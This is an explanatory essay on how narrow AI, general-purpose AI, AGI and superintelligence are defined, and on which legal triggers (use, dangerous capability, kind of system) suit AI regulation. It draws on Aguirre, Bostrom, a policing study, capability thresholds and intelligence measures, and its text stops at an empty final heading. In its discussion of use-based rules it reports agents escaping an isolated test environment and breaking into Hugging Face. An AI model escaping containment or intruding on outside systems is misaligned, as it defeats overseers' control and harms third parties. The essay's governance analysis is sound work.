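# Bounded-purpose AI, general AI and superintelligence: how to define them and why the line matters for governance

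## Narrow, general and superintelligent systems: the basic distinctions

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems vary widely in how many tasks they can do. Narrow AI does one job, such as playing chess or predicting the shape of a protein. General-purpose AI, such as the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, can write, translate, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ considerably. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best people across nearly all cognitive tasks.

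A bounded-purpose system is an AI system that its makers built, and that a regulator or customer approved, for a stated and limited set of tasks. Many bounded-purpose systems are narrow, but some are not, because a company can sell a general-purpose model for a single job. That possibility causes much of the difficulty in drafting rules about AI.

### How training produces narrow and general systems

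An ordinary program is a list of instructions, whereas the physicist Anthony Aguirre explains in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that an AI system learns to do tasks from data or experience, without explicit instructions. Nearly all prominent AI today consists of neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers called weights. Developers train a network by adjusting the weights a little at a time to improve its score on a task. For an image recogniser, the score depends on the probability the network gives to the correct label.

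The score used in training largely determines what a system can do. If developers score a network only on winning at Go, they get a system that plays Go and needs retraining for anything else. A language model's target, predicting the next piece of text, looks equally simple, but the training text contains the products of countless different tasks, and a network cannot predict it well without picking up some ability at those tasks. Aguirre is surely right that it is misleading to call language models narrow because of their target, as some people have. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, acquired many abilities that its trainers neither intended nor predicted.

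Three technical terms recur in debates about where to draw the line. Developers train a foundation model on broad data, and they or others can then adapt it to many uses. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review that collects 101 definitions of 69 terms, includes several definitions of "foundation model". One way to adapt such a model is fine-tuning, a further, much shorter round of training on chosen examples that makes the model better at one job or changes its manner. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Aguirre put the figure for the leading models of early 2025 at about 10^25 to 10^26. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds, they would need around a billion years to do that many.

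General systems can also be harder to predict than narrow ones. A top chess program makes moves that no human could foresee, but it goes on playing chess. Aguirre distinguishes a system's scope (the domains it works in), its behaviour (the sorts of things it does) and its results (the actual outputs). Only the results are hard to predict in narrow AI, while all three can be in general-purpose AI. This gives him another way to define narrow AI, as AI whose range of operation is about as predictable as that of conventional software. A system with predictable scope can still be unreliable, and Aguirre accepts that narrowness itself may cause weaknesses in unusual cases, some of them exploitable.

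### Capability, generality and autonomy

People often combine at least three distinct properties when they call one AI system more "advanced" than another. Capability is how well a system does a given task compared with people. Generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do, including tasks it was not built for. Autonomy is how far it chooses and carries out steps toward a goal without human direction.

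Real systems can be high on one of capability, generality and autonomy and low on the others. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins far better than any unaided person can, but it does little else and takes no action beyond returning a prediction for the sequence a scientist submits. A small language model that runs on a phone can attempt a poem, a tax question or a piece of code, but it does many of these tasks badly and also acts only when prompted. eBay's automatic bidder has autonomy but little capability or generality. The buyer sets a maximum, and the software raises the bid against rivals without further approval.

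The small language model and the bidding bot are Aguirre's examples, from *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human. His example of high capability, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, is slightly awkward because AlphaGo picks its own moves in pursuit of a goal, and elsewhere in the essay he describes superhuman Go players as narrow "agents". AlphaGo counts as unautonomous only because it acts solely on a Go board. A rule that uses the word "autonomous" will therefore have to specify what the autonomy extends over.

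An agent is usually defined as a system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on its surroundings through software or machines. Aguirre describes a spectrum from passive tools, which supply information and leave the action to the user, to agents that act with little oversight. Developers can move a language model along this spectrum by adding software, known as scaffolding, that lets the model search the web, run programs and work on its own earlier output. A model's autonomy therefore depends partly on the system built around it, so the same weights can run in a passive product at one company and in an agent at another.

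The three properties are also not fully independent. Aguirre gives the example of a 20-step task in which every step has to be right. Because the chances multiply, a system that is 97 per cent reliable on each step finishes the task about 54 per cent of the time, and one that is 90 per cent reliable finishes about 12 per cent of the time. A system that fails that often is of little use as an agent. Writing in March 2025, Aguirre thought this was the main reason general AI had mostly remained tool-like, and that deliberate design was only part of the reason. If he was right, the limit on autonomy loosens as models improve, even if nobody decides to loosen it. He also saw companies already turning toward expert-level autonomous agents.

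### Where the terms came from

The idea of a machine beyond human intelligence predates the terms now used for it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. His definition covers the level and range of a machine's capability but not its autonomy. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, whereas later writers attached warnings to the same idea.

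Gubrud (1997) used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, where he worried about arms races between states whose factories and armies could run themselves. He defined advanced AGI as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in almost any part of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. His test is whether the machine can replace a person who runs a mine, flies an aircraft or plans a battle. He also thought that reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing it, because a machine with human reasoning would not tire, would have direct access to databases and fast processors, and could be copied instead of educated for 20 years.

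Gubrud's phrase did not catch on, and others arrived at it separately. According to Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Shane Legg, who had worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and Goertzel spread the term. He learned of Gubrud's article only some years later. Goertzel was never wholly happy with the term. He points out that no real intelligence is totally general, since every system handles some kinds of problem better than others. He later proposed a formal measure of how general an intelligence is, as distinct from its degree, which is the same distinction as that between generality and capability.

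The standard definition of superintelligence comes from Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Such an intellect could run on a digital computer, networked computers or cultured brain tissue. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They accomplish things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

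In Bostrom's later wording, as Wilks (2019) quotes it, a superintelligence greatly outperforms the best current human minds across "many very general cognitive domains". Wilks explains that the definition has to mention many domains because machines have long beaten people in single ones, from arithmetic to chess, and a pocket calculator would otherwise qualify. But "many" is less demanding than the earlier "practically every", so a system with large gaps might meet the later definition and fail the earlier one.

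Aguirre objects to the phrase "human-level AI" because people differ enormously at any given task, so there is no single human level, and because an AI system will be far above people at some things while below them at others. He uses grades instead. "Human-competitive" general-purpose AI does a broad range of tasks about as well as an average person, and "expert-competitive" AI does most tasks at expert level with limited autonomy. "Full" AGI autonomously performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. He notes that no human meets that standard. Superintelligence is beyond full AGI, and he measures it against human experts collectively.

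| Term | Whom the system must match or beat | Over what range |
|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | Far surpass the cleverest person | All intellectual activities |
| Advanced AGI (Gubrud) | Rival or surpass the human brain | Almost any industrial or military work that needs human intelligence |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom, 1998) | Be much smarter than the best human brains | Practically every field |
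| Full AGI (Aguirre) | Match or surpass top experts | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence (Aguirre) | Far surpass human experts taken together | All domains |

Aguirre's full AGI comes close to what Bostrom called superintelligence, and some writers don't distinguish the two. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, defines superintelligence, AGI and strong AI alike as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive abilities in all relevant domains. A treaty that banned "AGI" on that definition would permit a machine that only matched the best human experts at everything.

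### Why weak and strong AI is a different distinction

"Strong AI" had a settled meaning in philosophy before technologists borrowed the term. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) distinguished it from weak AI, the claim that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, for instance because it lets researchers test hypotheses more precisely. Searle accepted that claim but attacked strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program really is a mind and literally understands things.

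Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that he did not eat it, although the story never says so. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook for matching one set of symbols to another by their shapes. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. With good enough rules, his answers would look like those of a native speaker, but he would still understand no Chinese. He concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding. Some critics replied that the whole system understands, even if the man inside it does not. Searle answered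 that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, so that the whole system was inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese.

Whether a program understands anything is a separate question from how many kinds of task it can do. Schank's program was very narrow, yet Searle was answering people who credited it with literal understanding. Conversely, if Searle is right, a machine could do every job in the economy and understand nothing. Gubrud said explicitly that his AGI systems need not be conscious, and Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence would be.

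Ordinary usage has blurred the meaning of "strong AI". Goertzel recalls that Ray Kurzweil used it for roughly what Goertzel calls AGI, with "narrow AI" as its opposite. Goertzel avoided the term partly because Searle had already used it for a claim about minds, and partly because its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed an unfair name for a very strong chess player like Deep Blue. Aguirre's glossary nonetheless lists "weak AI" as a related term for narrow AI. If a statute used "strong AI", a court would have to decide whether the term referred to having a mind or to range of abilities, so both "strong AI" and "weak AI" are best left out of legal drafting.

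### Aguirre's three circles and Tool AI

Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, draws the three properties as overlapping circles labelled autonomy, generality and intelligence. By "intelligence" he means capability, or competence at cognitive tasks. He places full AGI and superintelligence in the region where high levels of all three overlap, and he reads "AGI" as "autonomous general intelligence". Only humans were in that region when he wrote, and he wants governments to keep machines out of it.

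He considers systems in a single circle, like the bidding bot, the least problematic. Systems in two circles have wider uses and carry more risk, and managing them will take major effort. A general and highly capable "oracle" that only answers questions would be in one of these overlaps, and a self-driving car, which is capable and autonomous at one task, would be in another.

Aguirre uses the term "Tool AI" for AI that does not combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He describes it as a controllable tool for human use rather than an uncontrollable rival or replacement. The category is much larger than narrow AI because it includes general systems at human level and composite systems that join several components under human oversight. He does not claim that tools are inherently safe, and compares Tool AI to a chainsaw and uncontrollable AI to a pet tiger.

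Control is a separate condition that the circles don't show. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre says that people should be centrally involved in what the system does and should not delegate key decisions to it. To the degree that a system is autonomous, he says it also needs a guarantee that limits its scope of action. By a guarantee he means a probability for an event and a reason to believe that number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields publish figures of this kind, such as the mean time between failures. For software, he hopes mathematical proof can provide the guarantee, but concedes that it currently works only for quite short programs and simple properties.

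The essay therefore gives two tests for Tool AI, and a system can pass one and fail the other. An agent of modest ability that acts across many domains passes the first because it falls outside the triple overlap, but it fails the second if nobody can defensibly quantify what it might do. Aguirre also says that his grades are points on continuous spectra, so the edges of the circles depend on how one measures each property.

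### Bounded purpose and bounded capability

A system can have a bounded purpose, which limits what it is meant to do, without having a bounded capability, which limits what it is able to do. Suppose a bank builds a website chatbot on a general-purpose model and gives it a standing instruction to discuss only accounts and cards. The chatbot's purpose is narrow, but the underlying model can still write software or explain organic chemistry, because the instruction is only text that the model receives along with the customer's question. A chess program is bounded in capability as well, so it could not give legal advice even if someone asked for it.

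A system offered for general use can also be classed as narrow. Apple and Amazon offered the older versions of Siri and Alexa as helpers for everyday life in general, but Aguirre lists both as narrow AI.

A system can be limited by its stated purpose or by its capabilities, and identifying each limit requires different evidence. Contracts, manuals and labels record the purpose. A provider can quickly change it by rewriting them, but this does not change the system's capabilities, which only tests can reveal. When a hospital supplier fine-tunes a general model on radiology reports, the model gets better at them, but fine-tuning does not by itself remove the rest of what the model learned.

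Definitions of general-purpose AI often combine what a system can do with what it was designed to do. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* includes one that describes a system usable in many applications "for which it was not intentionally and specifically designed". Read literally, this means a developer who deliberately designed a model for every task could argue that the model falls outside the definition. Another definition in the same review avoids this problem by referring to models "designed for generality of their output", so the developer's intention to build a general system counts towards meeting the definition rather than against it.

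The review uses the term "governance misspecification" for laws whose key term is a poor stand-in for what the lawmakers cared about. One example is the Outer Space Treaty, which was meant to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space and did so by banning them "in orbit". The Soviet Union developed a system that could place nuclear weapons in space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit. An AI system's stated purpose can likewise be a poor stand-in for its abilities. A rule that exempts AI systems because their providers describe a limited use relies on the assumption that limited use goes with limited ability, which is false for the bank's chatbot from the day it goes online.

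## What a rule gains from separating bounded from general systems

Anyone drafting a rule about AI has to decide early what will trigger its duties. The trigger can be how someone uses a system, a dangerous ability the system has, or whether the system is bounded or general. Many rules combine these triggers, but it helps to consider them separately because they cover different cases and a regulator needs different facts to enforce each.

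### Use, dangerous capability and kind of system as triggers

A use-based rule attaches duties to a task, such as matching faces for the police or reading scans in a hospital. It applies to any system doing a sensitive job, however crude, but not to a powerful system until someone gives it such a job. To enforce the rule, a regulator has to know who is using which system for what. Contracts, manuals and inspections usually show this when each system has a few stable uses, which general-purpose AI often lacks. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) gives the example of an AI summary of a police incident report. The summary starts as a clerical convenience, but the stakes rise when a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. This can happen without a change to the software or a new contract.

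A use-based rule can also miss harm done before a system has any customers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part, citing an investigation by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. A list of regulated uses would have covered those agents only if it had included testing.

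A capability-based rule starts to apply when a system can do a specific harmful thing, such as break into well-defended computers without help. It applies however the product is labelled, even if no one has used the ability yet. The regulator needs test results, which require access to the model and people skilled at drawing out the ability. The rule misses abilities that nobody thought to test and harms that take little ability. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), incidents of AI "nudification" and sexual abuse material have greatly increased, partly because open models have made video deepfakes accessible to many people. A threshold for catastrophic abilities would not cover most of these incidents, but a ban on using AI to make such material would.

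A rule based on the kind of system puts duties on general-purpose AI because it is general, before anyone has shown a particular danger. Such a rule covers abilities that nobody foresaw, like some of GPT-4's. It also covers harmless systems, such as a small language model on a phone, and misses a narrow program that only designs toxic molecules.

Generality is hard to observe, so drafters look for a stand-in, often training compute. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) accept that regulators may find such inputs comparatively easy to observe and administer. But they consider them crude, because the same amount of compute can yield different abilities, a fixed threshold encourages developers to game it, and companies often keep the relevant figures private.

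### Safety assurance by intended purpose

Safety assurance means producing evidence that a product is safe enough before people rely on it, and keeping that evidence current afterwards. Product-safety law organises the work around the intended purpose, the use for which a provider supplies the product. Medical devices are a good example. Suppose a company makes software that examines CT scans of the head and flags possible bleeding, so that a radiologist looks at those scans first. In outline, the process has five steps:

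1. The maker states the purpose. The software is for adult emergency patients and certain scanners, and its flag changes the order in which a radiologist reads scans but does not replace the reading.
2. The maker lists the hazards. A missed bleed may wait in the queue for hours, a false alarm pushes another patient back, and a blurred scan may produce a meaningless result. For each hazard, the maker estimates severity and likelihood and adds a measure to reduce the risk.
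3. The maker tests the software on representative scans. If the test set contains 400 scans with bleeding and the software flags 380, it catches 95 per cent of them, and standard statistics put the true rate for similar patients at roughly 92 to 97 per cent.
4. After release, the maker and the hospitals compare the flags with the radiologists' final readings and report serious failures.
5. If the maker wants to change the software, or extend it to children, it shows the regulator how the change affects the earlier evidence and seeks approval again.

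The maker can use the statement of purpose to determine which hazards to look for and which scans count as representative. The hospital can later compare results against the same statement.

Now suppose the hospital gives its staff a general-purpose chatbot to "assist with clinical work". That purpose rules out almost nothing, so there is no clear point at which to stop listing hazards. Testing has a more basic problem, because a 95 per cent success rate is meaningful only for a given population of cases, and nobody can say what share of the staff's requests will concern drug doses, letters to relatives or research papers.

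Monitoring is still possible with a general system, but it is weaker. A radiologist's reading usually settles whether the patient was bleeding, but the hospital may never learn whether a two-page summary left out something important. Re-approval depends on the product changing only when its maker changes it, but a nurse can put a chatbot to a new use by typing a sentence. When the supplier replaces the underlying model, the hospital also has to doubt every earlier result.

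The hospital can recover much of the process by narrowing the job. Suppose it has a general model read the same scans and accepts only "bleed" or "no bleed" as an answer. It can then use the same 400 scans to measure the model's error rate as well as it can measure the specialised software's, because an error rate describes performance on a task, whatever else the model could do.

### The policing study: following the model

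Relins and Birks reach a stricter conclusion, that narrow and general-purpose AI need different assurance because people build them in different ways. To train a narrow tool, developers have to define the task, collect examples with known answers and measure how far the model's output is from those answers. A safety assessor needs the same things, so building the tool produces much of the safety evidence. An organisation that adopts a general-purpose model can skip this work because each new application requires only a prompt, so safety work becomes optional.

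The study examines how this change affects four properties commonly required in guidance on police AI: accuracy, freedom from bias, explainability and accountability. A risk score has an error rate, but a written assessment can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Relins and Birks point out that measurement is difficult even for program code, where success is relatively easy to check. They cite Rein (2025), who found that code that passed its automated tests was often still unfit for use. Bias in a narrow tool shows up as a difference in error rates between groups. In prose, it might consist of calling one group's behaviour "aggressive" and another's "distressed", which is hard to detect across thousands of reports. General-purpose models also write fluent justifications for their answers, but according to research cited in the study, these often do not reflect what produced the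 answers.

Accountability usually rests on a person who reviews an AI system's output. A police officer can weigh a risk score against what she knows about the case. If the software has written the whole analysis, she may have to redo it to find an error, which would save her no time. Relins and Birks therefore think that police forces cannot have both the promised productivity gains and meaningful review. This seems right for long analytical documents, but less so for outputs that are slow to write and quick to check.

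Their main rule for drafters is that the category "must follow the model, not the wrapper". A system that runs on a general-purpose model counts as general-purpose, however narrow the product looks. So does a chain of programs in which a general-purpose model performs any step, such as extracting details from free text for a narrow classifier to use. They want public bodies to prefer a narrow tool wherever the data and expertise to build one exist, and to record their reasons when they use a general one. They also call for a pause on operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until researchers have developed evaluation methods and gathered evidence for specific police tasks. An independent regulator would decide when to lift the pause, and could require re-evaluation when a model changes, because approval of one version is not evidence about the next.

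The study is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, and Relins and Birks draw on other people's findings rather than trials in a police force. They also concede that narrow AI has a poor record in criminal justice. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, notes that some predictive-policing software was right in less than one per cent of cases, and that other programs disproportionately predicted crime in Black neighbourhoods. This record arguably helps the study's case as much as it hurts it. Critics could count the failures because the programs made predictions of a fixed kind, but the failures also show that police forces sometimes deploy measurable tools that perform terribly, so being able to test a tool does not guarantee that it is safe.

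Basing a product's duties on its underlying model is sensible for some duties and too blunt for others. In the scan example, the hospital can measure errors on the finished product, whichever model is inside. It can't use that test to find out what was in the training data, whether someone can get around the model's restriction with prompts, or whether the supplier will replace the model next month. The model's developer is best placed to answer those questions. A drafter could attach the duty to answer them to the model and still judge performance on the product. The study's rule about chains would put software that uses a general model to tidy up dates in the same category as software that drafts risk assessments, which seems excessive if the developer can fully check the dates.

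### The case against AGI as a policy category

General-purpose AI already exists, so a rule can apply to it now. Artificial general intelligence is a more doubtful legal category, and critics object to it on several grounds.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that definitions of AGI contain value choices that their authors often present as technical. Intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, because calling behaviour intelligent both describes it and evaluates it as good in some way. Anyone who defines or measures intelligence therefore has to decide what is worth being good at. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI by whether systems outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which treats other work as less important. Some researchers leave physical tasks out of their definitions, while Steve Wozniak, the Apple co-founder,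 proposed a test that requires a machine to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee.

These choices can move the line a long way. Sarma and colleagues report that a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two targets sound similar. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes a note that its definition of AGI applies only to the term's use in that document.

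Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept value judgments in a definition, but object when the judgments go unacknowledged or when companies make them without democratic legitimacy. Legislators routinely make such judgments, for instance when they decide what counts as unreasonable noise. They can define their category by paid work if they are worried about unemployment, or by autonomy if they are worried about losing control of a system. The critique is therefore a strong argument against a statute that uses the term "AGI" without defining it and leaves a court or a company to supply the values, but it does not rule out a statute that lists the tasks a system must perform and the standard it must meet.

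Rehak's objection extends to general-purpose AI. He classes every existing system, including large language models, as domain-specific and denies that any of them is "general purpose" in a meaningful way. He argues that a language model can be applied in any sector because it will always return some response, which does not make it competent there. This point matters for drafters, because a definition that counts the tasks a system will attempt would cover almost any chatbot. His classification is less useful because it reserves the general category for systems that purportedly have creativity, consciousness and emotions. That puts a chess program and a language model in the same class, despite the difference between them that matters for testing.

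Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, wants policy-makers to drop the idea of AGI. In *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (2025), he attributes the idea to three mistakes. People imagine that machine intelligence can become general without limit, when real systems are good at what people build and train them to do. They credit machines with goals and an urge to survive, which are features of living things. And they assume that a clever enough machine would have power over the physical world and institutions, although power depends on resources and other people's cooperation. He argues that governments that accept these ideas will turn to sweeping controls over computing, when they should address particular applications.

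If Mueller is right, a rule that applies only once AGI exists may never take effect, and one designed to prevent AGI could do a lot of damage with no benefit. However, the distinction between bounded and general-purpose systems doesn't depend on any of the three assumptions. The hospital chatbot is harder to test than the scan software even if it has no goals and never gets any better. Mueller's preferred approach, regulating applications, also has the same gaps as any other use-based rule. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so before there was an application to regulate, whether or not they had goals.

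Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will be transformative but expect it to spread as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI methods advance faster than products are built, and that organisations adapt to those products more slowly still. They expect this to take decades, particularly in safety-critical work, where errors can have serious consequences and regulation already applies. They see no sharp point at which AI becomes a different kind of technology, so they favour resilience, the capacity to absorb many kinds of shock, over restricting who can build powerful models. They also doubt that developers can make a model itself safe against misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, so they think the better defences are downstream, in email filters and browsers.

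The historical comparison has some support. Sarma and colleagues cite research that found productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after the adoption of electricity. They also warn that software spreads much faster than electric motors did, with ChatGPT reaching 100 million users within two months. More importantly for a drafter, they separate the date when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from the dates when people widely use it and when it changes society. Labour policy can wait for evidence of economic change, but security policy often cannot, because a dangerous ability can do harm before many people have it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest on jobs and growth and weaker on cyberattacks, where one capable model in the wrong hands could be enough to cause harm, although they reasonably expect defenders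 to use the same models to find and fix flaws.

### Dangerous-capability thresholds as an alternative

A drafter who finds AGI too vague could avoid the term and regulate specific abilities. The main reason to do so, given by Sarma and colleagues, is that dangerous capabilities may arrive before AGI, however AGI is defined. This is more an argument than a finding, and language models drafted most of their report, with researchers directing and checking the work. But there is now at least one clear example. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's safety framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could make this judgment without settling whether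 Astra was AGI.

Several companies have frameworks of this kind. Anthropic, which develops Claude, defined a capability threshold as a level, fixed in advance, at which existing safeguards no longer suffice and must be strengthened. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes the criticism that most of Anthropic's thresholds had no numbers attached, which leaves a lot to the company's judgment.

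The thresholds also differ between companies. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared those for cyberattacks:

| Company | What triggers the threshold | What the test looks at |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably defended targets | What the model can do |
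| OpenAI, "Critical" | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems by itself, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad instruction | What the model can do |
| Google DeepMind | The model gives attackers enough extra help to add severe expected harm | Harm compared with a world without generative AI |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold since February 2026 | Not applicable |

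The same model could cross OpenAI's "High" line without triggering Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI looks at ability and Google DeepMind looks at added harm. Outsiders often can't check either judgment, since both companies rely on their own private tests. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum based on expected harm. For each method of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm from each success. They calculate this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm AI adds. In an invented example, AI raises attempts from 1,000 to 1,500 a year and the success rate from 2 to 3 per cent, and each success causes $1 million in damage. Expected harm rises from $20 million to $45 million a year, so AI adds $25 million. A further multiplier adjusts for how the developer releases the model. It is 1 for public access through the developer's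 servers, lower for restricted access and potentially higher for freely downloadable weights.

This would make thresholds easier to compare, but the inputs are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use one estimate that cybercrime costs around $500 billion a year worldwide, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the central estimate. Anterola and colleagues describe their settings as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons. A harm-based threshold also needs information about use, because the number of attempts and the damage from each, which are both in the formula, depend on attackers and victims as well as on the model.

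Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. Anthropic dropped its cyber category, for which it had never fixed a threshold, although it still evaluates cyber abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework after Astra had come close to the critical cyber level. Some revision is sensible as knowledge improves, but a threshold constrains a company little if the company can move it when its own model gets close. A regulator would therefore need to set the threshold or at least approve changes to it.

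A more fundamental difficulty is that thresholds only cover abilities that somebody has listed. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), there is no consensus on how to account for abilities that are dangerous in combination. For instance, a model might be below the thresholds for both deception and hacking but still be dangerous because it can do some of each. Experts also disagree about which smaller skills make up a given capability and at what level it becomes critical.

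OpenAI's leaders have begun to propose limits on general capability. Exame reports that in November 2026 the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on a common ceiling and stay below it until they can monitor their models better. One measure he proposed is perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they would be. About a week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

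Perplexity would be awkward to use in a rule because companies train on different data, and because improvements made after the main round of training can raise a model's abilities without changing its score from that round. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures. His uncertainty about what comes next is also a reason to care about generality, because nobody can write a specific threshold for an ability that nobody has foreseen, and unforeseen abilities are much more likely in a general model than in a chess program.

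A sensible rule could therefore require developers of general systems to test widely, and use dangerous-capability thresholds to decide what they must do about the results. Regulators would still classify products with a fixed job by their intended purpose, including those that run on a general model, as long as the model's developer also met its own duties. The generality test would not cover the narrow program that designs toxic molecules, so a capability threshold would have to apply to it directly.

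## Measuring capability, generality and autonomy

A legal definition that refers to capability, generality or autonomy needs a way to measure it. Researchers have proposed several measures, including a formula that cannot be computed and a set of video games. The same system can perform close to human level on one measure and far from it on another.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to people, animals and any possible machine. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

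Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from everything the agent has seen so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
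- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Σ means that we add up the weighted rewards, and Υ(π) (upsilon) is the agent's final score.

For example, success in an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as equal success in one with a 20-bit program. A perfect Go program earns reward in Go but little elsewhere, so it scores poorly overall. The formula therefore combines capability and generality in one number. It doesn't measure autonomy, because it assumes that the agent chooses its own actions.

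Nobody can calculate this number for a real system, because there are infinitely many environments to test and no general method can find K. To prove that a program is the shortest, you would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those run for a very long time before they produce anything and others run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can always distinguish the two. A computer can approach the true value by finding shorter programs, but it has no general way to confirm that it has found the shortest. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore calls the measure "only asymptotically computable". To approximate it, Legg and Veness generated random programs as environments, ran an agent in each for a limited time and averaged the rewards. The result also depends on the programming language used to measure length, since a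 program that is short in one language may be long in another.

Legg and Hutter justify giving simpler environments more weight by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects this justification. The objection matters in practice because any faithful simulation of a hospital would need an enormously long program, so competence there would add almost nothing to the score. The formula is a useful statement of what "general" could mean, but a regulator can't apply it.

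### Chollet's view: intelligence as learning efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, after allowing for what it already knew and how much experience it needed. He argued that skill itself is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. If one system learns a new board game in ten rounds and another needs ten million to play equally well, they get the same score on a skill test, but Chollet would call the first far more intelligent.

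Legg and Hutter's formula also gives fast learners somewhat higher scores, because slow learners miss early rewards. Unlike Chollet's definition, it does not lower a system's score for knowledge its builders put in beforehand.

*ARC-AGI-3*, from Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation (2026), builds on this idea to define AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system could therefore outperform every expert in today's economy and still not qualify, if it needed far more examples than a human to learn each skill. Chollet's approach suits a drafter who is worried about unforeseen uses, because a system that learns quickly can soon do things nobody listed. It is less suited to a drafter worried about a particular harm, since a model that learned hacking inefficiently can still hack.

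### Levels of AGI

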